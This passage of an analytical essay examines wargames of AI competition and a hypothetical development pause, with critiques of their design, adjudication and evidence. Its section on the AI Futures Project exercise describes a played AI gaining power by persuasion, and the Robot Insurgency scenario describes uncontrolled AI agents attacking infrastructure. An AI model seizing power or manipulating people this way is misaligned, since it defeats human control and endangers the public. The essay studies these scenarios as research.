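The game has three turns, each representing three months. In each 50-minute turn, teams confer for ten minutes, talk with others for thirty and write orders for ten. With an introduction, adjudication and a debrief, the game takes about five hours. Year-long turns would make the pause look more fragile, as yearly rounds did in RAND's repeated game.

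Playing three turns in full is better than playing six with gaps. Organisers who run out of time often skip ahead, but Rubel warns in an essay appended to *Wargame Pathologies* that skipping ahead means assuming decisions the players never made.

### Choosing the adjudication

Rubel distinguishes rigidly assessed games, in which rules and tables determine what happens, from freely assessed ones, in which umpires decide. The outcome of a rigid game has some significance if the rules represent reality well. In a free game, the umpires may know what situation they need for the next turn and construct a plausible story that leads to it. Free games can expose a flaw in a plan, but Rubel says they can't show who would win.

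In a matrix game, as Hogan and Brennen describe it, participants judge an action by listing reasons why it would or wouldn't achieve its goal. An umpire can turn those reasons into odds and roll dice to decide the outcome.

Dice cause problems too, because a few unlikely rolls can decide a game. In a board game at the US Naval War College, a weak fleet scored a hit only when a ten-sided die showed one or two. It hit five times in a row, which has a chance of about 0.03 percent, and crushed a stronger fleet. A player on the losing side protested that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Rubel sympathises, because most wargames are played only once, so there are no other runs to compare a freak result with.

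The alternative to dice is a table that always gives the same result for the same moves. A table makes the effect of players' decisions clearer, but players can exploit its regularity. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who noticed that his computer game switched from two-minute to thirty-second turns when missiles were approaching, and who kept his radars off until the switch. Dice are better for the pause game because a real cheat can't be sure whether anyone will notice.

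| What the umpire rolls for | Chance |
|---|---|
| The other government notices a secret training run | 30% per turn |
| The other government gets a false warning about an honest developer | 5% per turn for each developer |
| A training run produces a more capable model | 0% in its first turn, 40% in its second, 70% in its third |
| A team's action in its own words succeeds | 25%, 50% or 75%, with the umpire's reason written down before the roll |

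The designer should work out the probabilities over a whole game before anyone plays. A developer that trains secretly from the first turn has an 82 percent chance of getting its model by the end, and the other government has a 66 percent chance of noticing. If each honest developer has a 5 percent chance of triggering a false warning each turn, 37 percent of games with three honest developers and three turns will have at least one false warning.

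All these odds are guesses, so the report should include them. Players should see them too, because Perla found that players who know the range of outcomes are more willing to accept an unlikely one as bad luck instead of suspecting the umpire.

The Intelligence Rising play shows what can happen when an umpire has to improvise. The main actors had agreed to stop most work on new AI capabilities. Alphabet's player then openly started research towards AGI. China attacked the company's headquarters, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. The game master later wrote that Alphabet could plausibly have kept its research secret, and that a dice roll should have determined whether it did, but the move had surprised him. Alphabet's player had wanted to act in secret but hadn't understood how. Confusion about the rules therefore contributed at least as much to the war as any player's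 strategy did.

A trial run might have revealed the problem. The nine-step procedure by Whetzel and colleagues includes a prototype test before data collection, after which designers may need to revisit the rules or even the scope of the study.

### A second version with inspections

*Next-generation wargames*, by Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, helped to introduce the experimental wargame, which is designed like a controlled trial. According to Letchford and colleagues, the researcher must assign players to versions of the game at random, change one thing at a time, repeat the game under the same conditions, record behaviour as automatically as possible and avoid nudging players towards the expected answer. Human umpires make exact repetition difficult, so SIGNAL doesn't use them.

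The second version of the pause game adds one rule. Each turn, a government may demand to inspect one site in the other country. The host can refuse, but all players will know that it did. Inspectors find a real training run 80 percent of the time and wrongly report one 5 percent of the time when there is none. South has an innocent reason to refuse because of its military computers.

North begins by thinking that Cedar is as likely to be cheating as not. After a clean inspection, the chance that Cedar is cheating should fall to

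$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

North can then be 83 percent confident in Cedar. If inspectors found only 70 percent of real runs, that confidence would fall to 76 percent. In the coordination game with a cost of 20, a country needed to be 80 percent confident in its rival before it would hold back. A small change in an invented detection rate could therefore determine whether inspections preserve the pause, so the researcher should test more than one rate.

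Players in the first version may well propose an inspection themselves, which would make the versions harder to compare. The agreement in that version therefore forbids entry to other parties' sites and takes a year to amend. Inspections might also help even if the inspectors learned nothing, because they give a worried government something peaceful to do. A third version, in which governments can call a formal meeting but not an inspection, would separate this effect from the effect of what inspectors learn.

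The umpire can reduce the role of luck by rolling all the dice beforehand and using the same sealed list of results in one game of each version. The players will still differ between the two games, so the comparison needs many such pairs.

Tecott (2022) notes in *Article Review 157*, a review of Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' article, that immersing players more deeply can make it harder to isolate the effect of one factor. She also questions the article's advice to strive for "realism, not prediction", since a well-designed game played many times should change our expectations about what a factor does. Her argument is strongest for comparisons between versions of a game. If the pause failed in 60 percent of games without inspections and 30 percent with them, that would be evidence that inspections help players like these, but not that 60 percent of real pauses fail.

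### Recording and debriefing

SIGNAL's online version logs every move and chat message, whereas important conversations can go unrecorded in the board version. Players also complete surveys before and after play about their education, politics, work experience and knowledge of security, according to GCN's *Can data-rich war games improve decisions?* (2019).

In each turn of the pause game, every team writes down its orders, its main reason for them, and its estimate of the chance that each developer is cheating. Teams do this before learning the turn's result because people easily misremember what they expected. Asking about cheating every turn may make players more suspicious, but this would happen in both versions of the game.

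Stephen Downes-Martin, a contributor to *Wargame Pathologies*, estimates that 90 percent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone records it immediately. This is only a rule of thumb, but it is a good reason not to let players leave early. Players should write their own accounts alone before the umpire reveals the secret orders and opens the discussion. The discussion should start with when each team made its decisions and what would have changed them. The umpire should also ask what players wanted to do but thought the rules prevented, since the answers can expose artefacts that nobody noticed during play.

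### How a design can produce the finding

If the designer removed the private talks and the actions that players describe in their own words, and let North choose only sanctions, sabotage or withdrawal, the pause would almost certainly fail. The report might then conclude that suspicion destroys agreements, when the limited choice of moves could have caused the failure. Readers can check for this problem by looking for the full list of moves, counting those that could calm the situation, and finding out whether the umpire refused any others that players asked for.

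Even the full pause game is biased toward breaking the pause, because each developer has two moves that break it and one that keeps it. If all five teams chose at random from their listed moves, the pause would survive a turn only 1 time in 108. Players don't choose at random, but bored or confused players may come close to doing so.

Leaving out a role can have the same effect and is harder to notice. If Birch is left out, for example, nobody outside South has evidence that Cedar is honest. The reader should compare the list of players with the actors who could have changed the outcome, and find out who spoke for the absent ones. If the umpire did, the report should include the instructions the umpire followed.

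An umpire who shares the sponsor's view is harder to detect. The Naval War College's Global game in 2000 explored whether networked forces benefit from very fast decisions. A small group of experts, working for the organisers, played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they approved aggressive action quickly, so the American side struck first and won decisively. The organisers judged fast command a great success, but Rubel, who observed the game, thought the leadership's behaviour was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

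Tecott warns that umpires sometimes push a game where they want it to go without acknowledging "their thumb on the scale". But umpires can also have good reason to overrule the dice. In a Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, umpires restored a carrier that American bombers had sunk, and historians have cited this as evidence of overconfidence. Rubel defends the umpires because the dice had produced a very improbable hit. He finds it more telling that the planners seem to have ignored a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed their fleet.

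Readers should check who paid for the game, who chose the umpire, and whether the report lists the umpire's rulings with reasons. It is a bad sign if every correction the umpire makes helps the sponsor's plan, or if the report announces that the game "validated the concept". If the game was properly logged, a second umpire with no tie to the sponsor can rule on the same moves and see whether the outcome changes.

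Old assumptions can bias adjudication even when the umpire is neutral. Rubel recalls a computer model that rated aircraft only 25 percent effective at night because its programmers had written that part before night-vision equipment was available. Nobody noticed until air commanders in a game complained about their results. Estimates of how easily a government can spot a secret training run could also go out of date without anyone noticing, so a wargame report should give the source and date of its odds.

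Finally, players who know that a turn is the last don't have to worry about how others will respond later. Rubel lists this among the reasons why people are more aggressive in games than in reality. In the pause game, the umpire books the room for five turns but tells players only that the game will last at least three and stop without warning. Readers of a game's results can check when the agreement broke and whether players knew the schedule. If most breaches came in an announced final turn, the schedule may have caused them. An announced end is realistic, however, if the pause being modelled has an expiry date, since real signatories would face the same temptation.

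## What wargames of AI competition have found

Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game in which confusion about secret moves helped start a simulated nuclear war, has the longest record of the AI wargames described here. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. RAND and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have since run games with different player roles and rules, which helps in judging how much the results depend on a game's design.

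### How Intelligence Rising works

A game usually has four teams, which play the American and Chinese governments and two companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Every team may take two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. It also divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. The chart ends in "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

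Teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's and can keep some secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for budget, soft power, hard power and cyber power. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, another roll determines whether the system is safe, and safety research during the game improves the odds. Each team has its own victory conditions, but in some outcomes everyone loses.

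A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Most of the 43 games had 8 to 12 players, although games at conferences had 20 to 60. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The organisers found players by word of mouth, mostly among people already interested in AI risk, and held about half the games in Britain.

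### Findings from three people's memories

The findings come from what the three facilitators remembered. They had a form for recording what happened in each game, but filled it in for only 17 of the 43. A fourth author, who hadn't run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games and asked them to separately list their answers to three questions. He then led a session in which they grouped the answers.

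The facilitators took the sensible precaution of writing their lists separately, but they had been comparing notes for years. They had also designed the game and ruled on the players' moves. The form may have influenced what they remembered, too. It listed eleven themes for them to rate, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for talent, and all four of these are among the twelve patterns they later identified.

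The results include hardly any counts, so when Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that something happened "often", a reader can't tell whether they mean 15 games or 35. These recollections are better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does. They are too weak to support Axios's claim that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition.

### Races, theft and attacks by the losing side

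The companies nearly always raced when their research was public. They told both governments how important safety was, but spent most of their own research effort on capabilities. Near the end, they hurried to fill the gaps in their safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This may be because teams often reached the technology on the final turn, when a team that waited would have had no later turn in which to benefit. Ignorance of the risks explains it less well, because many of the players worried about AI safety in their own lives.

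The game with the nuclear war ended differently. The war left China's rival close to collapse, and China then chose to spend years checking its system before fully deploying it. This may not have been one of the 43 games, or the facilitators may not count a delay by a team with no rival left to race. Either way, it suggests that the players' caution depended on the size of their lead.

Theft of trained models or research secrets was among the most common events. Governments hacked companies and bribed their employees, and companies hacked each other. Some teams that led for most of the game neglected their security and lost their advantage in the last turn.

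Several teams often finished together, partly because of such thefts. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The attackers were usually a government and its country's companies acting together, generally through cyber operations. Some games ended in conventional war and a few in nuclear war. Good safety work didn't prevent these attacks, because the losing side also feared having to live under the winner's values. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize TSMC's chip factories, which set American developers back but did not stop AI progress.

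Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In those games, at least one party with large research resources usually broke the agreement. But the facilitators remember pauses that began before anyone had reached the most advanced systems, and say these often prevented a catastrophe. So their claim that no team delayed deployment doesn't mean that players never slowed down.

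### What the rules made likely

The facilitators conclude that governments react too slowly to AI, but the game's design contributed heavily to this result. The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and they had companies get ahead unless governments acted early. Governments could also take only two policy actions in two years, which made them look slow. Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, had typically fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

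In 2023, the designers added a chart of possible policies to the game, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their analysis. Their complaint that government players lacked inventive policies therefore applies only to games in which players had to devise policies themselves. Comparing the two sets of games would show whether the chart helps.

The rules may also encourage cheating. After an agreement, the facilitator can privately ask each party whether it will comply or defect, which reminds every team that it could cheat. Teams might cheat less often if they had to think of it themselves and spend one of their two actions on it.

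The finding about American elections is weaker still. Every second turn, dice determine who wins the presidency, and the facilitators say that a change from a Democrat to a Republican usually damaged trust and agreements. They describe China as more consistent, but the rules include no comparable event for China. The players were mostly from Europe and the United States, and even the Americans had trouble switching to a president from the other party. The game recorded how these people imagined Republican and Chinese leaders. In reality, a Republican president agreed to the September 2026 dialogue with China, although a dialogue is much less than a treaty.

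### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a single government. For two hours, 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The participants hear about a crisis, discuss options prepared by their fictional staff, and recommend what the president should do. They then receive the next part of a story RAND has written in advance.

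These exercises therefore need no adjudication. They also show only how one side deliberates, since nobody plays a rival who can respond. By Rubel's standard, which requires players to face the results of their decisions, they are closer to structured discussions than to wargames.

RAND had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios by the time the first report appeared in October 2025, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. He says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. The four reports discussed here cover 27 exercises and share a main title.

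*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for help.

The participants disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to act aggressively and bypass the usual government procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China, though nobody could find out whether China would have accepted one.

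*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a wargame in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world. In the first turn, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls.

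The discussion in the first turn kept returning to China. If China was the attacker, participants thought the United States should mobilise to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted China in an international coalition. If the attacker was a rogue AI, the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate with it on networks at the same time, so participants looked for steps useful in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

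A second team playing the Chinese leadership would make this scenario much more informative. China would be suffering similar attacks and might suspect the United States. It could then see an American mobilisation as the second stage of an attack, and the American team would have to deal with China's response.

The four groups also differed greatly in makeup. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 members. RAND looks for themes across all the groups, which is reasonable for collecting ideas but could hide differences between officials and analysts.

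*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of Viral Uplift, with 119 participants in total. In this scenario, an accidentally released virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. They wanted better biological surveillance and early warning more than any other capability.

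The report on Societal Warfare, also from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former officials, academics and law students, struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. They also concluded that hostile propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. This may be true, but nobody played the audience, so it is the players' interpretation of a scenario in which the propaganda had already worked.

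The long lists of capabilities that participants said the government needed call for similar caution. The exercises are meant to find out which capabilities people wish they had in a crisis, and participants don't have to pay for them. The lists help identify gaps in preparation, but not which gap to fill first on a limited budget.

### Tsunami and Breakwater

RAND has also made games about relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one about national leaders who must absorb AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Tsunami covers both the race to build AGI, which is the subject of most of the models in the earlier sections, and what happens as states deploy it.

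Breakwater focuses more narrowly on when the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme, by cyberattack or military force, to slow it down. It is also designed to study how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the players' willingness to take risks, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable.

Preventive attack is a good subject for Breakwater, because attacks by the side that was behind are the most alarming pattern in Intelligence Rising, and the facilitators cannot tell from memory what triggered them. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents Breakwater's results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. A game built around preventive attack will also make players think about attacking, so Breakwater is better suited to comparing the conditions under which they attack than to estimating how likely an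 attack is.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, one player acts as the AI. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, and about 25 tabletop exercises informed it. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which his character became more capable. He began by rolling dice. The AI's possible goals range from harmless to dangerous, so the other players can't assume it is loyal or hostile.

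Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his. But a game may also overstate an AI's abilities. In one game, the AI gained power by persuading people long before it was superhuman in general, and a participant later doubted that real systems would be so persuasive. Someone has to decide how persuasive the AI is, and that decision can determine who wins.

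In one version of the exercise, a competent American government that was worried about AI led an international agreement to pause it, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily.

China had much less to bargain with than the United States, which had more computing power and influence. Even Brazil was afraid to support China's proposal. In the American version, China accepted a deal because it would otherwise have lost the race. These are only two games with different players, and the second began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Two people involved thought that China could have played more boldly. The comparison is worth repeating with an earlier start.

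Other groups have adapted the format. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a version that explores what AGI would mean for animals, which its organisers wrote after running the original exercise once without changes. Their game in Warsaw had four rounds in three hours. Players represented governments, AI laboratories, meat producers, animal advocates, funders and the media.

### Patterns across the games

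| Pattern | Where it appeared | What in the design favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers or governments keep racing despite the danger | Intelligence Rising, AI Futures exercise | Victory conditions in one, a late start in the other |
| Attacks on a rival's AI programme or data centres | Intelligence Rising, AI Futures exercise | Scores for cyber and hard power in Intelligence Rising |
| Taiwan's chip factories become a military concern | Intelligence Rising, AI Futures exercise | Both games treat computing power as scarce |
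| Officials can't tell who attacked them | Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare | The attacker's identity is uncertain in both scenarios |
| Several teams finish together | Intelligence Rising | The facilitator can announce an independent discovery that everyone may use |
| An AI takes over by persuasion | AI Futures exercise | One player has the AI's goals |

The first three patterns are the most interesting because they appeared in games by different designers. The reasons for a pattern can differ between games. In Intelligence Rising, China usually threatened Taiwan to obtain its chip factories or deny them to others. In one AI Futures game, missiles had destroyed many of the world's data centres, so a month of Taiwanese chip production made up a larger share of the remaining computing power.

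Still, the two games aren't independent tests, because both draw heavily on people who already worry about AI and have read many of the same arguments about races and Taiwan. The AI Futures exercise and *AI 2027* also share their designers' assumptions, so citing either to confirm the other would be circular. It would be much stronger evidence if games among Chinese officials, or among investors who think the danger is exaggerated, produced the same races and attacks.

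Some differences between the games come from which actors have a player. In Intelligence Rising, AI is a technology that works or fails on a roll of the dice, so it can't persuade anyone. In Robot Insurgency, the rogue agents never communicate. Neither game is evidence against takeover by persuasion, because neither allows it.

### Where the games and the race models agree

Players in Intelligence Rising neglected safety in close races, as most race models predict. China's caution after the nuclear war fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes fewer risks when its rivals are far behind. The attacks by trailing teams are consistent with Root's model of sabotage.

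Participants in Two Moonshots were in effect arguing about how large the advantage of being first is and how much weight to give the danger. RAND's race model has a term for each, but it assigns each term a single value for the whole country, whereas in the exercise advisers to the same president argued for opposite policies.

The studies agree less about remedies. RAND's race study suggests that countries will keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate that rest on common knowledge of the risks. Yet many Intelligence Rising players already knew the risks and raced anyway. They may have been playing their roles faithfully, but their behavior is a reason to doubt that knowing the danger would be enough without a way to verify restraint.

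### Moves and risks that the models leave out

Players also made moves that the two-country race models don't include. They bribed a rival's researchers, pooled their cyber defences, merged companies into public-private partnerships and lobbied the other side's government. In one example from Intelligence Rising, Tencent recruited talent through its popular video games.

The most promising addition is a promise to the loser. After years of watching losing teams attack, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that whoever wins will respect the other side's autonomy. In RAND's race model, such a promise would raise the value of coming second. In the earlier example, being first was worth 100, being second was worth 20 and a lone accelerator gained 16, which was more than the cost of 10. If the promise made second place worth 60, the gain would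 be

$$g = (0.5 - 0.3)(100 - 60) = 8$$

This is less than the cost, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Each country would still accelerate if it was less than 80 percent sure that the other would hold back. The loser would also have less reason to launch a desperate attack.

The winner would have to keep the promise after becoming strong enough to break it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this would require technical safeguards inside the AI systems and inspections to check that developers had installed them. Rivals would then have to cooperate closely on their most secret technology. A modeller could represent the problem by adding a final move in which the winner chooses whether to keep the promise.

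In Intelligence Rising, unlike in RAND's model, a second team joining the race increases the danger, because every team that deploys makes its own safety roll. If each system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe rises to 51 percent when two teams deploy. Holding back can therefore be the best response to a rival that has already accelerated.

Yet the facilitators don't remember any team holding back at that point. Players may have cared more about meeting the victory conditions than about the extra risk, or they may not have worked out how much risk they were adding. A facilitator could easily investigate this by telling half the teams the combined risk before they decide.

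The possibility of theft also makes racing less attractive. If a country that holds back can steal the leader's work, it has a better chance of finishing first, so a country gains less by accelerating alone. Players in Intelligence Rising seldom seem to have reasoned this way, perhaps because they discovered the theft only in the last turn, after they had used up their research effort.

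## Testing how well wargames and game theory predict decisions

Wargames and race models can agree with each other and still be wrong about what real governments and companies would do. One way to test them is to disguise a real conflict and ask people to predict a decision the researcher already knows. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*) did this with strikes, business deals and a dispute that nearly led to war.

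### Eight disguised conflicts

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three forecasting methods. Some participants, mostly students, read about a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists did the same, knowing that Green wanted to test predictions based on game theory. Other students role-played the parties until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and Green counted the result as their forecast.

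The role-plays were like short wargames without an umpire. In one, about a dispute over nurses' pay, five people played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They wore name badges and could talk privately, and the two sides had to accept the mediator if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes.

Green began with six conflicts, and *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three. He later dropped one of the original six, about a drug company's board, because no one played the other side, the company's customers. It was also the only conflict that game theorists forecast more accurately than role-players, with 84 percent of forecasts correct against 76. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight.

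| Conflict | Chance | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners dispute pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers decide whether to buy new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
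| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players did best in all eight conflicts. If they and the game theorists were equally good at forecasting, the role-players would come out ahead in all eight only once in 256 times. Their most common forecast was correct in seven conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. The exception was the artists' protest, where the government gave in and the role-players' most common forecast was only similar to that outcome.

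Most people expected a different result. Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others to guess how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for student role-players.

### Objections to the experiments

It isn't clear that the game theorists used game theory. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. Five economics students rated the explanations given for predictions in the first study for signs that the writer had applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Predictions whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right more often (48 percent versus 33 percent), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

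Green accepts that he tested game theorists' knowledge rather than game theory. A better test would have each game theorist write down the players, moves and payoffs and then solve the model. Erev, Roth and colleagues argue more generally that one well-chosen experimental example can show that a theory is sometimes false but gives little evidence of how useful the theory is as an approximation.

Only 21 of the 558 game theorists whom Green first contacted completed a questionnaire. Most of those who gave a reason for refusing said they were too busy, but ten thought that game theory didn't suit the conflicts or that the descriptions lacked detail. Armstrong thinks self-selection helped the game theorists' score because the keenest ones volunteered. Self-selection may also have excluded some of the most careful game theorists.

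Other commentators, including the economist Alvin Roth, suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green therefore chose his three new conflicts from the kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast. The game theorists improved from 26 percent correct on the earlier conflicts to 39 percent on the new ones, but the role-players still got 63 percent.

Another critic, Bolton, argued that designing a role-play requires game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about the debate. A designer does have to decide which parties matter and what each wants. But Green and Armstrong took most of their descriptions from news reports, a documentary and interviews, work that doesn't require solving a game-theoretic model.

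Armstrong was not a neutral referee, because he had collected much of the role-play data himself and had already argued that role-playing would be more accurate. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, says he expected reviewers to reject Green's paper. With the editor's permission, he told Green in advance that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. He deserves credit for disclosing this, but someone who expects game theory to predict better should repeat the experiments, as both Armstrong and Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, suggest.

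All the forecasters, including the role-players, chose from short lists of possible decisions. The researchers compiled most of these lists after the conflicts had ended and made sure that every list included the actual decision. Nobody has such a list in a live conflict, so 62 percent is probably too high an estimate for real forecasting.

### Experts, students and people answering alone

Expertise made little difference to accuracy. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) asked 41 conflict experts to forecast the same eight decisions. Their unaided judgement was right about a third of the time, roughly the same as students'. When they worked systematically from similar past conflicts, they were right 45 percent of the time, still well below the student role-players.

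There is much less evidence on whether experts would play a game the way students do. In the nurses' dispute, two of the 22 groups consisted of experienced union negotiators, managers and mediators. Both were still bargaining after 90 minutes, while the other groups typically took an hour or less. When Green asked the two expert groups how the dispute would have ended, both picked the actual decision, as 16 of the 20 other groups had done.

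Two groups are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that students might predict the terms of a settlement well and its timing badly. Poor predictions of timing would be a problem for the pause game, because a government might withdraw while the others were still talking. Officials may also know things about their own governments that students can't learn from a briefing. So Reddie's question about elite and non-elite play remains open.

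Survey experiments are a cheaper alternative to wargames. Researchers give respondents a scenario, vary one detail at random and ask what they would do. Green's comparison of people judging alone with people role-playing wasn't a survey experiment, but it suggests that the two formats can give very different answers. For the supermarket deal, 15 percent of the people judging alone were right, compared with 75 percent of the role-playing groups, even though both had the same description and options.

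Interaction between the players probably explains much of this gap, because in earlier work Armstrong and a colleague found that solitary judges were no more accurate when they also read the role descriptions. The comparison with surveys isn't exact, since Green's judges predicted other people's decisions and survey respondents usually state their own. But like the judges, survey respondents have to imagine how the other side would reply, while players see the replies as they interact.

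Roles can change people's judgement even when they don't interact with each other. Green describes an experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues in which participants learned which side's lawyer they would play, then all read the same legal case. Each group's estimates of a fair judgment favoured its own side. So asking survey participants to answer as the American president, for example, measures something different from asking them what the president should do.

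### Forecasting a bargain from three numbers per party

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita makes forecasts with a formal model instead of a game theorist's impressions. Experts estimate each party's position on a line, its influence (how far it could persuade others if everyone tried their hardest) and its salience (how much priority it gives the issue). *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes his original model and a more complicated successor.

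Suppose the five parties in the pause game are bargaining over how many months to extend the pause.

| Party | Preferred extension (months) | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government of North | 12 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Government of South | 6 | 80 | 0.75 | 60 |
| Alder | 0 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Birch | 9 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Cedar | 3 | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

The weights in the last column add up to 200. If we add them in order from the shortest extension to the longest, the running total passes 100 at South, so the weighted median is six months. In the original model, parties that move voluntarily move towards this median.

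They may also challenge one another. Suppose Alder is deciding whether to challenge North, and it values winning at 100 and losing at 0. North's salience of 0.6 serves as the chance that it resists. If it does, Alder wins with a probability that depends on each side's power and supporters, say 30 percent. A challenge is then worth

$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times (0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 0) = 58$$

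If Alder does nothing, the model normally assumes that the situation is equally likely to stay the same or change. Staying the same might be worth 50 to Alder. Any change would bring North closer to the median, and therefore to Alder, which might be worth 70. Waiting is worth 60 on average, more than a challenge, so Alder waits. If North's salience were 0.5, a challenge would be worth 65, and Alder would make one. The researcher repeats this comparison for every pair of parties, from each party's side.

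In the newer model, parties also don't know whether a rival is a hawk or a dove, or whether it would retaliate if attacked. They start with even odds and revise them as they observe its behaviour. With five parties, there are 20 two-party games in each round, one for each ordering of each pair. The parties look only one round ahead, and Bueno de Mesquita says he had to add some arbitrary rules to make the model usable. These simplifications make it somewhat like an agent-based model.

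The original model's reputation rests largely on evaluations by Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. A profile of Bueno de Mesquita on the Hoover Institution's website quotes Feder as finding it accurate 90 percent of the time on scores of issues, in forecasts made before the events. Bueno de Mesquita puts the total at more than 1,700 cases. But a 90 percent success rate means little without a comparison, and Green pointed out that in Feder's 1995 evaluation, the analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 percent of the time.

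Bueno de Mesquita replies that the model and the analysts were both right about the general direction, but that the model was exactly right about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the analysts. He concedes that most of the evaluations don't explain how they measured accuracy.

Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* reports Feder's stronger claim that the model was right whenever it disagreed with the experts. If the model and the experts were each right in exactly 90 percent of the same cases, that claim could be true only if they never disagreed. So the disagreements must have been about precision, or the figures must be rounded or come from different cases.

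In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock said a model should also have to beat the average of several experts' forecasts, a tougher test because that average often beats 80 percent or more of the individual experts. They also wanted a neutral body to set the scoring rules in advance and publish the data. In Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita agreed to take part in such a test.

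Other researchers had already tested the original model on European Union decisions, where it did much worse than in Feder's evaluations. One of them, the political scientist Christopher Achen, found that an average of the parties' positions, weighted by influence and salience, did at least as well as any of the more complicated models. In the pause example, that average is 6.3 months, which readers can calculate from the table.

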